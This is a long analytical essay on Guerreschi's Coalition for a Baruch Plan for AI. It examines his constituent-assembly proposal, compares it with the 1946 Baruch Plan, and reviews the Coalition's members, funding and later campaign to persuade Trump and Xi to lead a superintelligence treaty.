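According to the prospectus, the initial $15 billion would have to grow five to ten times every year for the Lab to stay at the frontier, unless somebody found a much more efficient way to build AI. At the lower rate, $15 billion becomes $75 billion after one year and $375 billion after two. In line with this growth, Guerreschi's later *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, written between Donald Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration, puts the Lab's needs at "several hundred billion dollars". According to the prospectus, the Lab would also support itself within three to four years, but by the third year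 the same growth rate would require almost $1.9 trillion, more than any group of small and medium-sized states could plausibly borrow.

### From Annapolis to Geneva

Guerreschi attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan to the way governments negotiated it. He thinks a constituent assembly could succeed, with delegates meeting for a limited time to draft a founding charter and adopt it by majority instead of unanimity.

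In *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention*, Guerreschi and Roberto Savio, an adviser to his campaign, cite an American precedent for the proposal. Delegates from five of the thirteen states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a larger convention, which met in Philadelphia in 1787 and adopted a federal constitution by a simple majority of state delegations. The constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and all thirteen had done so by 1790.

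The version for AI, pieced together from several of the texts, would go like this:

1. As few as seven "globally diverse" states agree on the assembly's mandate and on rules for electing it.
2. They recruit dozens more states, until they have what Guerreschi calls a critical mass.
3. These states convene an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications. In October 2023 he planned it for Geneva in 2025, and gave it two months.
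4. The delegates look for wide consensus but decide by vote. The letter to OpenAI specifies a supermajority, though elsewhere he praises the simple majority of 1787.
5. The charter becomes binding when 65 per cent of the participating states have ratified it.
6. New conventions revise the charter at regular intervals, and latecomers may join at any stage.

The Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* (2024) weights votes in the assembly by population and national income. Guerreschi presents this as temporary, until the three billion people who cannot read or have no internet connection have caught up. In the submittal, he is also ready to give the "AI superpowers" substantially more votes as a compromise. The Philadelphia precedent does not support weighted voting, since each delegation there had one vote, whatever its state's size or wealth.

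Under the op-ed's proposal, the United States and China could join only together, presumably to stop either from capturing the organisation before the other arrives. This rule gives each country a veto over the other's membership, even though the process was designed to prevent countries from blocking a treaty by withholding consent. Guerreschi accepts that the plan cannot achieve its safety aims without both countries.

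In the spring of 2024, Guerreschi wrote in a short post, *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*, that he was close to gathering the first five to seven states and that dozens more would then follow fairly easily. According to the prospectus, he had consulted the Geneva missions of four unnamed African and South American states, and two members of the European Union had shown preliminary interest. A former Italian defence minister and a former president of Apple signed the Open Call, but as individuals. The summit, intended as a new Annapolis Convention, was postponed from June 2024 to November, and then to the spring of 2025.

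### Was Baruch's authority a world government?

Guerreschi writes in several texts that Baruch's plan would in effect have created a "federal and democratic world government". He defends the phrase most fully in the essay on Geneva. He argues that the Authority would have been a government because it would have held a near-monopoly on violence and on a future source of energy, and that it would have been federal because states and private companies would have run the nuclear plants. He calls it largely democratic, but admits that it would have had no elected parliament, few checks on its power and extra weight for a few states.

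Baruch's speech, as published by Atomic Archive, supports only part of this. A world authority with a monopoly on atomic weapons would have been an enormous change, but every state would have kept its army, taxes and courts, and Baruch wanted "as little interference as may be" with existing economic arrangements. Guerreschi adds that control would eventually have extended to biological and chemical weapons. Baruch hoped that success in controlling atomic weapons would make it possible to deal with those too, but none of his fourteen numbered measures gives the Authority power over them.

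"Federal" fairly describes part of the Baruch Plan. Nations would have kept the safer atomic work under licence, and national atomic bodies would have been subordinate to the Authority where its work required it. But the word doesn't fit the dangerous plants well. Guerreschi describes national programmes building and running them under the Authority's licence and oversight. Baruch proposed spreading the plants around the world, but with the Authority having complete managerial control of production and owning the product. Guerreschi therefore understates the Authority's ownership, while exaggerating how much the plan would have governed.

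As for "democratic", Baruch told the delegates that governments belong to their peoples, but his plan contained no elections and no assembly. The Authority is more accurately described as a world monopoly with one function. The difference matters to Guerreschi's case because he wants readers to draw inspiration from what was politically possible in 1946, which was a proposal by one government for a monopoly over one technology.

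He also writes that the Authority would have had an eleven-member board, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and six others elected for two-year terms, and that no state could have vetoed its decisions. Baruch's speech mentions neither a board nor a voting rule. The Security Council had eleven members in 1946, and the UN Atomic Energy Commission had the same members plus Canada, so Guerreschi may have confused the commission with the Authority it was negotiating about.

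Guerreschi is closer to the truth about the missing veto, but it wasn't missing from the plan that Baruch presented. Baruch objected only to the veto over punishment, and the veto over decisions came up later in the talks. Papers published by the United Nations (1946) include a Mexican amendment under which no government could have vetoed the Authority's performance of its duties. The working committee had not yet agreed to the amendment when it sent on the draft report. The American delegation had argued in July for leaving administrative decisions to the Authority, so the negotiations could plausibly have produced a board without vetoes.

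### Sanctions

Baruch told the Commission that punishment lay "at the very heart" of the security system. Guerreschi's op-ed describes the plan's monopoly, its facilities and its supposed board, but does not mention punishment.

His own proposal once included penalties. In June 2023 he wrote that states or firms developing dangerous AI would face "severe embargos, or even surgical joint military action". He compared this to strikes on the nuclear facilities of rogue states and cited a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in *Time* magazine. He also wanted withdrawal from the organisation to have very serious consequences, but did not specify them.

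These penalties are harsher than anything Baruch named in public, and much less worked out. Baruch listed five offences and insisted that no great power could block their punishment. Guerreschi does not list offences, say who would order an embargo or a strike, or deal with the veto over punishment. His penalties would also apply to anyone who builds dangerous AI, whether or not they have signed. Bombing a country that never signed is much harder to defend than Baruch's argument that the veto must not protect states that break their own "solemn agreements".

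Later texts omit the penalties. The October 2023 essay, the letter to OpenAI, the submittal and the Lab prospectus all promise a ban on unsafe AI, but none names a consequence for a state that ignores it. The op-ed does not mention a ban, only an international AI safety institute alongside the Lab. Guerreschi's *Building a democratic global governance of AI through a public-private consortium*, from early 2024, describes a trusted enforcement mechanism as plausible once the United States and China have joined, which means enforcement would begin only after the two most important targets had agreed to it.

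This may have been tactical, as talk of military strikes would make it harder to recruit seven small countries. Guerreschi also acknowledged in 2023 that the new organisations might fail to prevent superintelligence, turn into a global dictatorship or oligarchy, or even bring on a nuclear war if a great power opposed them. He relied on the quality of the founding assembly to guard against all three risks.

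### What the American precedent can support

The proposal therefore depends mostly on the constituent assembly, and the history of 1787 gives it some support. Guerreschi is right that a group of states once escaped a unanimity rule by starting again under different rules. The Articles of Confederation, which joined the thirteen states before the constitution, could be amended only if every state consented. The Philadelphia delegates got round this by writing a new charter that required only nine ratifications.

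But the American states already belonged to a union. They had fought a war as allies, shared debts and sent members to the same Congress, which endorsed the call for the convention. Guerreschi and Savio note that the states wanted a stronger union because the existing one was failing to protect their economies and security. The closest equivalent to that union today is the United Nations, and Guerreschi proposes to begin outside its Security Council framework.

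The nine-state rule also had a limit that he does not discuss: the constitution took effect only among the states that ratified it. Rhode Island sent nobody to Philadelphia and stayed out until May 1790, when the union of the other twelve states was threatening to cut off its trade. Rhode Island gave in to a much larger union, but an AI union without the United States and China would have far less computing power than they do. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity for AI, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Even if every other country ratified the charter, the union would have only roughly a tenth of that capacity.

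The talks of the 1940s support the same conclusion. Guerreschi blames the veto for killing the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union did veto it in the Security Council in 1948. That autumn, however, a large majority of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, endorsed the plan. The vote had no effect because the plan needed Soviet participation, and the Soviet Union was still building its own bomb.

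He also has a modern precedent in the International Criminal Court, which began with a proposal from Trinidad and Tobago and gained 124 member states with help from a coalition that grew to 1,600 non-governmental organisations. This is good evidence that small countries and campaigners can create a serious institution. However, the United States, China and Russia have not joined. A court can do useful work without them, but a ban on superintelligence that left out the United States and China would miss the countries most likely to build it.

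In the Open Call, the association contends that the world lacks a better way of making treaties, "not political will". Chatham House, the London policy institute, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It finds that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry, and that lasting governance may come only after a crisis, when doing nothing is worse than co-operating. If that is right, a better procedure would have little political will to build on.

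### His answer to the holdouts

Guerreschi recognizes that the superpowers can decline to take part. He argues that their approval should come at the end of the process, because any plan that needs it at the outset will fail, as Baruch's did. He relies on two things to bring them in later.

One source of leverage is the supply chain for AI chips. Guerreschi takes the idea from a former chief executive of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, who had suggested that European countries aim for "mutual dependency" instead of self-sufficiency. ASML relies on German suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf, and Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips. If Germany, the Netherlands and Taiwan joined early, the coalition would control a part of the supply chain that neither superpower could easily replace. Guerreschi compares the result to nuclear deterrence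 and adds that it would allow the parties to cap how much computing power anyone uses.

This is the best part of his answer. It would give the coalition something much like a sanction, although he presents it as an incentive. But it has weaknesses. As he acknowledges, the European firms also depend on American suppliers. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so it is unlikely to lead a campaign to pressure Washington. Chips already in American data centres would keep running after deliveries stopped. The governments he reported consulting in 2024 were mostly African and South American, while the Dutch, German and Taiwanese governments have the leverage.

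His other inducement is to give temporary economic advantages and extra say in decisions to the first seven states and the first seven AI companies that join. Guerreschi's *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* lists the benefits for states as advanced AI of their own, digital sovereignty and more leverage in other negotiations. States do want these benefits. The Oxford Martin group thinks that mid-sized economies probably cannot build frontier AI alone and face a choice between dependency and weakness. Guerreschi also argues that smaller countries would gain bargaining power even if the superpowers never joined.

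Most of the reward depends on the Lab, however, and a lab with a small share of the world's chips would have to match companies with far more. Guerreschi's *Why should leading AI labs join an open coalition* proposes that the leading companies join and bring their capabilities with them. He bases this on public remarks by their chief executives. Sam Altman had described a global version of the 1787 convention as his "platonic ideal" for governing AI, and in October 2023 Guerreschi compared him to Baruch. Unlike Baruch, who spoke for the President, Altman could not commit the United States to anything. Guerreschi accepts that the companies answer to their host country's interests, so they could join only with the consent of the government that his method was supposed to do without at the start.

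In the October 2023 essay, Guerreschi conceded that the danger might be urgent enough for "just a few key nations", with companies and intelligence agencies, to go ahead temporarily in a smaller group. Others have since based their whole plan on such a group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) begins with a coalition led by the United States and China, which would limit the amount of computation used to train AI and check compliance by tracking chips. Guerreschi kept the assembly in his plan for longer. He carried the Initiative's aims and methods over to the Coalition, and his January 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, still called for a "Radical Treaty-Making process". He later made the campaign depend on the leaders of the United States and China, the two countries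 he had planned to admit last.

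## The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI: founding, members and money

The Coalition was a new name for an existing campaign. On 23 April 2024, Guerreschi's *Launch of the Coalition for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative* invited individuals and organisations to join a coalition behind the initiative he was already running. Supporters could sign the Trustless Computing Association's *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024) until 1 July. That same week, he announced a successor named after the Baruch Plan.

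The Coalition's own pages give different dates for its founding. The Trustless Computing Association's *Partners* gives 1 July 2024, the day the old call closed, while the announcement went out on 5 July. In his first appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, Guerreschi dated the announcement to September 2024 and the launch to 18 December 2025. That year must be a mistake for 2024, because he calls Donald Trump the president-elect in the same appeal, and in January 2025 he wrote on LessWrong that the launch had happened "last December 18th". The September date has no obvious explanation. Most likely he convened the Coalition at the start of July 2024, spent the following months recruiting and writing, and held a formal launch on 18 December.

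Those months produced a 90-page *Case for a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* and a new Open Call for people and organisations to join.

In *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI*, Guerreschi planned to recruit non-governmental organisations first and states afterwards. He described the 1946 plan as international control of dangerous nuclear research, arsenals, facilities and supply chains. This is roughly what Baruch took from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The announcement does not mention sanctions or the veto.

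In the LessWrong post, Guerreschi argued that the United States and China could not define the treaty alone, because other countries would refuse to obey strict bans and intrusive oversight unless they had helped to write them. He had already proposed extra votes for powerful states, and he now also offered them a larger share of AI's benefits. In late 2026 he counted ten NGOs as members of the coalition, but no states.

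### Who joined

The Coalition started with six partners, including Guerreschi's own association. Some of them were NGOs only in a loose sense.

The World Federalist Movement is the oldest and has the strongest record. It has campaigned since 1947 for democratic institutions above the nation state, and it convened the large coalition of NGOs that backed the International Criminal Court. Guerreschi's hope of starting with NGOs and small states rests largely on that success. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the movement's working group on AI, is its link to the Coalition.

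The working group has also sought change through the United Nations. In a submission on the Pact for the Future, which UN members adopted in September 2024, the World Federalist Movement asked for a global framework for AI "as a matter of urgency" and for the Pact to set out how to create it. This approach is compatible with Guerreschi's plan but more conventional than a constituent assembly.

PauseAI is an international protest and lobbying group led by Joep Meindertsma. It wants a halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. AITreaty.org, founded by Tolga Bilge, collected signatures from hundreds of AI experts in support of a treaty and has been drafting one. The European Center for Peace and Development, which is linked to the UN's University for Peace, researches and teaches peace and development.

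The sixth partner was the International Congress for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, a project that Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale and the Carnegie Council, founded to give more countries a part in governing AI. Wallach also sat on the board of the Trustless Computing Association, which admitted in 2024 that the Congress was dormant and that neither it nor AITreaty.org had yet become an NGO. The Coalition therefore began with perhaps four established organisations, including its convenor.

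By the time of the first Manifund appeal, Guerreschi reported that the coalition had grown from six NGOs to ten and had more than 30 advisers, team members and volunteers. He still gave the number of NGOs as ten in early 2026 and again that autumn, although by then he also claimed more than 40 advisers and, on a looser count, more than 100 "members, advisors, and supporters".

### Why they joined, and whether they remain

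The members have said very little in public about their reasons for joining. The closest to an explanation is PauseAI's *CBPAI*, a message to volunteers on the chat service Discord. It describes the goal as an international treaty and organisation that would adapt Baruch's principles "to prevent vetoes and geopolitical tensions". It also asks for help setting up the coalition and its communications, since most of the website and social media accounts did not exist yet.

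PauseAI did not specify in the message which vetoes it meant. Given Guerreschi's plan for a constituent assembly, it probably meant the veto over adoption, which Baruch had not proposed to remove.

PauseAI contributed time as well as its name. The first Manifund appeal lists everyone who had given at least 20 hours, and the entries add up to 1,815. Guerreschi gave 750 hours. Felix De Simone, a grassroots organiser who had joined PauseAI, gave 220 and Meindertsma gave 130, together almost a fifth of the total. Wallach gave 80, and Whitfield and Bilge gave 60 each.

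The Coalition itself is the only source for its later membership. In early 2026 Guerreschi still named PauseAI Global (the international group, separate from PauseAI US), AITreaty.org, the European Center and Wallach's Congress among the ten. He listed only the World Federalists' working group on AI, not the whole movement. This is a smaller claim than the earlier description, though it may simply be more precise. His autumn 2026 appeal repeats the number ten without naming the members.

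In an update around the end of 2025, Guerreschi described a "major strategic pivot" by the Coalition, away from engaging many states and towards persuading people who influence Trump. The World Federalists, who have argued for broad, democratic institutions for decades, now belong to a campaign aimed at about a dozen people. None of the founding partners appears to have publicly endorsed or criticised the change.

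### A pause campaign and a frontier laboratory

PauseAI's membership is also odd because the group wants work on the most powerful AI to stop, while the Coalition launched with Guerreschi's plan for a jointly owned AI laboratory. The Trustless Computing Association nevertheless called PauseAI's proposal for a global organisation "100% aligned with ours".

The two aims are compatible in principle. A treaty could first stop dangerous development everywhere, and an international laboratory could then work below a safety limit. The 1946 plan was similar in that the Authority would have taken over the research on explosives that nations gave up. Using that plan as a model for AI means accepting that someone will continue the dangerous research.

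The laboratory's planned budget is hard to reconcile with the halt PauseAI wants. Guerreschi listed several hundred billion dollars of funding for the laboratory among the Coalition's primary goals, and the money was meant to keep it at the frontier. If the halt worked, the laboratory would have nobody to keep up with, so a budget of that size makes more sense if the race continues. Some of the money could pay for public services that run on existing AI, but those would not require a state-of-the-art laboratory.

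PauseAI's message to its volunteers mentions the treaty and the organisation but not the laboratory. The same is true of Guerreschi's funding appeal of early 2026, which puts preventing superintelligence first. That emphasis suits PauseAI much better, but Guerreschi also writes sympathetically in the appeal about people who would rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that permanently denied them its benefits. The Coalition seems to have played down the laboratory without deciding whether it still wants one.

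### A quiet launch

The AI-safety community mostly ignored the launch. On 30 January 2025, Guerreschi introduced the Coalition on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI risk discuss ideas. He praised the site's "unique culture of rigorous analysis" and asked for criticism and alternatives. The post has a score of 11, which is low for the site, and no comments. The first Manifund appeal also drew no comments.

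The silence suggests that a community already worried about superintelligence did not think it had to respond to the Coalition. It is poor evidence against the plan itself, because nobody gave a reason for not responding. The post was a two-minute introduction that left most of the argument to a linked article, and LessWrong filed it as a personal blog post, which gives it less prominence than a front-page one. It also called the Chinese president "Qi" throughout, although the proposal depended on persuading him.

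Some people in the same community were more interested. PauseAI had already joined the Coalition, which received its first sizeable grant within weeks of the post.

### What the Coalition has raised

Guerreschi's budgets have always far exceeded his income. In *Funding* (2024), the Trustless Computing Association asked for $80,000 for that year and $1.5 million over three years, or ideally $5 million so that it could involve NGO partners from a balanced mix of regions. Two full-time volunteers were then doing the work, helped by 32 advisers. Earlier support had come from two European Union agencies, one individual and the association's own spin-off company.

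The first Manifund appeal was for much less, enough to cover one full-time person and about $400 a month for digital services. It raised nothing. By then Guerreschi was the only full-time volunteer, and he reported putting in $3,000 of his own money.

The record since then is short, and only part of it has outside confirmation.

| Date | Source | Amount | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | First Manifund appeal | $0 | The appeal's public total |
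| February 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $60,000 | The Coalition only |
| October 2025 | Ryan Kidd, through Manifund | $10,000 | Manifund's grant record |
| Mid-2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $45,000 (notified) | The Coalition only |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which evaluators advise Jaan Tallinn on where to give his money. The Coalition appears in neither the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) nor its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The $60,000 grant could still have happened, because both lists cover only "most" recommendations and the fund also makes Speculation Grants, which it can pay before a round is complete. A Speculation Grant to an applicant that later received no recommendation would probably not appear in the published table.

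The $45,000 may have come the same way. Guerreschi reported it around the middle of 2026, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not expect to announce that year's main recommendations until September. In his autumn appeal, he still gave the Coalition's total as $70,000, so it is unclear whether the money had arrived.

These are small sums by the standards of the field. In the 2025 round, the fund's evaluators recommended $34.33 million in grants. They recommended about $1.6 million of that for MIRI, which also campaigns for an international treaty, although most of MIRI's share depended on it raising matching donations.

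Kidd's grant is the best documented. He helps run MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers, and is one of the "regrantors" who distribute a budget from Manifund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists his $10,000 under the title of the Coalition's campaign for a US-China treaty. Only three of his grants in that funding cycle were larger. His reasons are still unknown. When Austin Chen of Manifund approved the grant and asked for context, Kidd promised to share more the next day. A year later Guerreschi was still asking for the explanation, which he thought would be "the most useful thing on this page".

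### Living on $7,500 a month

Guerreschi puts the Coalition's spending at about $7,500 a month. In autumn 2026 this covered a full-time executive director (himself) and a part-time chief operating officer, with no office. At that rate, the $60,000 would have lasted eight months, from February to October 2025, and Kidd's grant about six weeks more.

At $7,500 a month, the Coalition would have spent $150,000 over the twenty months, but the grants listed above total $115,000 even with the $45,000 included. Either the Coalition spent less for much of the time or smaller donors made up the difference. Guerreschi has written of "recurrent and extended funding gaps", which suggests that spending did fall.

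His running totals of volunteer hours are just as rough. He claimed more than 1,500 at the launch and more than 2,100 in early 2026, but only "some 2,000" in the autumn.

The shortage of money has also limited what the Coalition can do. By mid-2026 Guerreschi was complaining that overhead and fundraising took far too much of his time, and was considering either a bid for $500,000 to $1 million or an "acqui-hire", in which another organisation would take on the team. The $45,000 was not enough to host a planned event in Washington properly. That autumn the Coalition, by then a registered Italian non-profit with an American fiscal sponsor, was seeking $30,000 to get through the next 90 days and about $800,000 for the 18 months ahead. The larger sum would let it spend almost six times as much each month as it does now.

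## The Coalition's campaign for a treaty led by Trump and Xi

In the autumn of 2025 the Coalition gave up recruiting states and began trying to reach people who might influence Donald Trump. It called the new campaign The Deal of the Century, referring to a global AI treaty that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping would lead together. Others were using the phrase too. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?*, an opinion piece from July 2025, urged Trump to use his talent for deals to prevent a race with China to dangerous superintelligence.

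### From many states to two men

In January 2025, Guerreschi argued on LessWrong that other countries would not obey a treaty that the United States and China wrote alone. A year later, he wrote in his funding appeal that "it is all in the hands of two men". He argued that even a perfect treaty among a hundred nations would be worthless without the United States and China, that Xi was unlikely to join a treaty led by others and Trump certainly would not, and that there was little time left.

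The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the later one concerns whose agreement a treaty needs to matter at all, and the earlier one whose agreement it needs to work everywhere. The later position is also more realistic about power, since the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing capacity and the Coalition had recruited no states.

But Guerreschi never answers his own earlier objection. If the Brazilian or Indian government had reason in 2025 to resist a treaty written by the United States and China, it still had that reason in 2026. Such governments also have different priorities from the Coalition. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that consultations before one of the 2026 summits drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while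 most other groups put safety first.

The change also brought back a veto, since either Trump or Xi can block the treaty. Guerreschi had designed his constituent assembly so that no single state could stop a treaty from being adopted.

The Coalition reasons that Xi is willing to agree to a treaty, so Trump is the obstacle. Several people Trump listens to are uneasy about superintelligence, and the Coalition believes it could persuade a few of them to approach him together. It expects Trump to like the idea because a treaty would let him finish what President Truman started in 1946.

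### Xi's willingness

Guerreschi bases the first step on Xi's calls for global AI governance since 2023. Xi continued these calls when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, saying the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

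Much of what Xi means by "global governance", though, concerns access to AI. Quartz (2026) reports that he presented China as the leading champion of open-source AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and promised training programmes for developing countries. He also criticised nations that put their own security above that of others, which listeners took to be about American controls on chip exports. Twenty-nine countries signed up there to a new AI co-operation organisation based in Shanghai. None of this commits China to stop at any level of capability. Open release is also hard to combine with a ban on superintelligence, since nobody can recall the copies. Chinese officials may have noticed this problem, since they were discussing limits on foreign access to their most capable models.

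A treaty that reliably prevented superintelligence would need intrusive checks, and China has objected to much milder ones. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes American rules from January 2026 that require advanced chips sold to China to pass through the United States for testing. The rules increased Chinese fears of tampering and backdoors. Inspectors inside Chinese data centres would presumably worry the Chinese government more.

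The nuclear precedent may not appeal in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls telling a counterpart in a Beijing conference room that the Americans and Soviets had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build up nuclear co-ordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This single anecdote suggests that a plan named after an American proposal to Stalin may need a different name in Beijing.

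There is good evidence that Xi will talk about AI safety, and some evidence that he would like to be seen leading on it, but it is a guess that he would sign the Coalition's treaty.

### Trump as the bottleneck

The claim about Trump is much better supported. On his way home from Beijing in May 2026, he said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". By September he had agreed to an AI alert system with Xi but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November he opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

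Anyone who wants a treaty has to change Trump's mind, and few campaigns have made that their whole plan. But Guerreschi calls Trump "the bottleneck", which implies that the rest would follow once he changed his mind. That is too hopeful, given the doubts about Xi.

Guerreschi's reasons for thinking that Trump will pursue a treaty are mostly political. In the early 2026 appeal, he puts Trump's approval at 35–40 per cent and cites a poll in which 77 per cent of American voters supported a strong international AI treaty. An unpopular president would benefit from a popular success, but that doesn't mean Trump will choose this one, especially when an easier one is available.

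In *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump, reports a poll that also found 77 per cent support, but for a less demanding deal with China to keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Such a deal would leave both countries free to build whatever they liked, and it is close to what the administration set out to negotiate.

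### The people around Trump

The Coalition's targets have included Vice-President JD Vance, the strategist Steve Bannon, the investors Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and Tulsi Gabbard, whom Trump made director of national intelligence. Others run AI companies or laboratories: Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft. Pope Leo XIV and the broadcasters Tucker Carlson and Joe Rogan have also been targets.

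Guerreschi concludes from an analysis of more than 517 articles and videos that most of the people profiled hold deep humanist values and are "privately uncomfortable" with an unconstrained race to superintelligence. Several of these people have voiced fears in public, but articles and videos are poor evidence of what they feel privately or of whether they would use their influence with Trump to seek a treaty.

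People who fear superintelligence do not necessarily want a treaty with China. Amodei is among the most worried people on the Coalition's list, but while Trump was in Beijing for the May summit, his company, Anthropic, published a paper advising the United States to get further ahead. The paper described two scenarios for 2028. In the better one, quoted in Sinocism's *Trump meets Xi; The new vision of building a constructive China-U.S. relationship*, Washington has tightened export controls and defended its lead in computing power. Anthropic wrote that it supported engaging China on safety as far as possible, and that such engagement was most likely to succeed from that position of strength.

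The Coalition's targets may not match the people who now influence Trump on AI. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was on its target list at the end of 2025. According to Fudan University, he moved in March 2026 to an advisory role as co-chair of the President's council on science and technology, and by May the main American voice on AI talks with China was Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. Guerreschi's appeals do not list Bessent as a target, a striking omission for a campaign that depends on knowing which dozen people matter. The lists end in "and others", though, so the Coalition may have profiled him.

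Bessent's public reasoning offers the campaign little support. He said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance". A treaty to end the race would require him to give up the lead that he thinks made the talks possible.

### The parallel with Truman

The Coalition now uses the Baruch Plan to pitch a treaty to Trump. Baruch presented the plan on the day Trump was born, and in an earlier update for donors Guerreschi wrote that it was within an hour of the birth. He expects Trump to find it irresistible to "succeed where Truman failed" and earn a legacy "worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes".

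The appeal to Trump's birthday is harmless flattery and might work. Guerreschi also claims, more seriously, that Truman acted in "a very similar political context", but the most important difference is that Truman's country was the only one with the bomb. Trump has no such monopoly to give up. Fudan University cites a Stanford report that put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular leaderboard in March 2026. This could help the campaign, since each side would be giving up something real, whereas Moscow had no bombs to give up under the Baruch Plan. But the treaty would then be a bargain between near-equals, which the Baruch Plan was not.

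The pitch to Trump also weakens the plan's first assumption, that Xi is willing to co-lead the treaty. Guerreschi says the treaty would secure American economic leadership and "prevent Chinese dominance". The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI's *The ASI Race*, a draft programme for a meeting in Rome, asks whether a US–China deal could "contain China". Chinese officials can read these documents too, and it is strange to ask Xi to co-lead a treaty that would contain China.

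### The Strategic Memo

The campaign's main product is the *Strategic Memo of The Deal of the Century*. The Coalition published the 356-page version 2.6 on 30 December 2025. Guerreschi calls it "an operational playbook" rather than a policy paper. The memo centres on profiles of at least fourteen people, each covering the person's interests, philosophy and predictions about AI, with a strategy for persuading them. It also describes scenarios in which enough of them join in persuading Trump.

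Guerreschi promised the next edition, version 3.0, for 30 January 2026 and then for mid-February, and he wanted a version 3.5 ready for Trump's first summit with Xi. In the autumn of 2026 the Coalition was on version 2.9, and 3.0 was still in draft.

Pages 124 to 136 matter most for a comparison with the 1946 Baruch Plan. Guerreschi describes them as covering enforcement mechanisms "designed to prevent both ASI [artificial superintelligence] and authoritarianism". The text of those pages could not be obtained. His summaries list no offences or penalties, and they omit how the parties would vote and whether the United States or China could block its own punishment, though the chapter itself may cover all of this.

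Guerreschi makes one claim about authoritarian rule that can be assessed. In the early 2026 appeal, he says the treaty would be likely or highly likely to prevent both superintelligence and global authoritarianism, because of its "inherent dynamics" and some deliberate design of the treaty-making process. He doesn't explain those dynamics there. His older plan relied on a broad founding assembly, in which many countries would keep watch on the powerful ones. A treaty led by two presidents, one of whom heads a one-party state, starts with much less of that protection, so the memo would need to provide it some other way.

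He takes the danger seriously and would accept only a treaty that reduces the concentration of power and wealth, which is a demanding condition for Trump and Xi because they are the two most powerful men in the world.

### The tour, the letter and the roundtable

The Coalition's first "Persuasion Tour" went to the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington in October 2025. Guerreschi had projected 15 to 20 contacts and reported more than 85. Of these, 18 came from national security and 23 were officials at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The officials included senior advisers to two of the people the Coalition wants to reach. Guerreschi also hand-delivered letters to staff at the three companies' headquarters. He put the cost at about $180 for each "high-value meeting".

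By Guerreschi's account, the tour's most concrete result was a route to introductions to two of his ten main targets. The tour produced no reported meeting with a target and no promise from anyone to raise a treaty with Trump. The counts come only from Guerreschi and vary between updates. He mentions more than 26 meetings with laboratory staff in one update and 23 officials in the next.

He defined success in 2026 as getting three or four influential people to agree, before Trump's first summit with Xi, to approach Trump privately and together and present the treaty as "peace through strength". Success would also mean that over the year the Coalition had more than 150 dealings with people who could make introductions, more than 30 with the targets or their senior staff, and five to eight substantive meetings with the targets themselves.

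Guerreschi expected the summit in April, but it took place in mid-May. He reported no joint approach to Trump. A second tour, first planned for February and then for March and April, was to cover Washington, Rome and the area around Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. He did not mention the tour in his later updates. He had warned donors that he needed at least $100,000 to hire staff for it, and he did not raise that amount.

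The Coalition instead published an open letter to Trump on 12 May, the day before his state visit to Beijing began, telling him that the deal was "yours to strike". Guerreschi says the Coalition "routed" the letter, without saying to whom, and reports no reply. The letter came too late to shape the agenda. Fudan University notes that the two countries' trade teams had been working on AI before the leaders met.

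The Rome meeting was planned as a one-day, invitation-only symposium at Palazzo Falletti. According to the draft programme, last changed on 11 March, participants would discuss whether the Vatican could go beyond moral guidance and help lead the way to a treaty. The date of 18 June was tentative, the partner organisation was "to be confirmed", and follow-up sessions were listed for 4 and 5 June, two weeks before the symposium. Guerreschi's updates since 11 March do not mention a symposium. Around the time of the Pope's encyclical on AI, the Coalition published an essay on a possible alliance between the Vatican and Anthropic.

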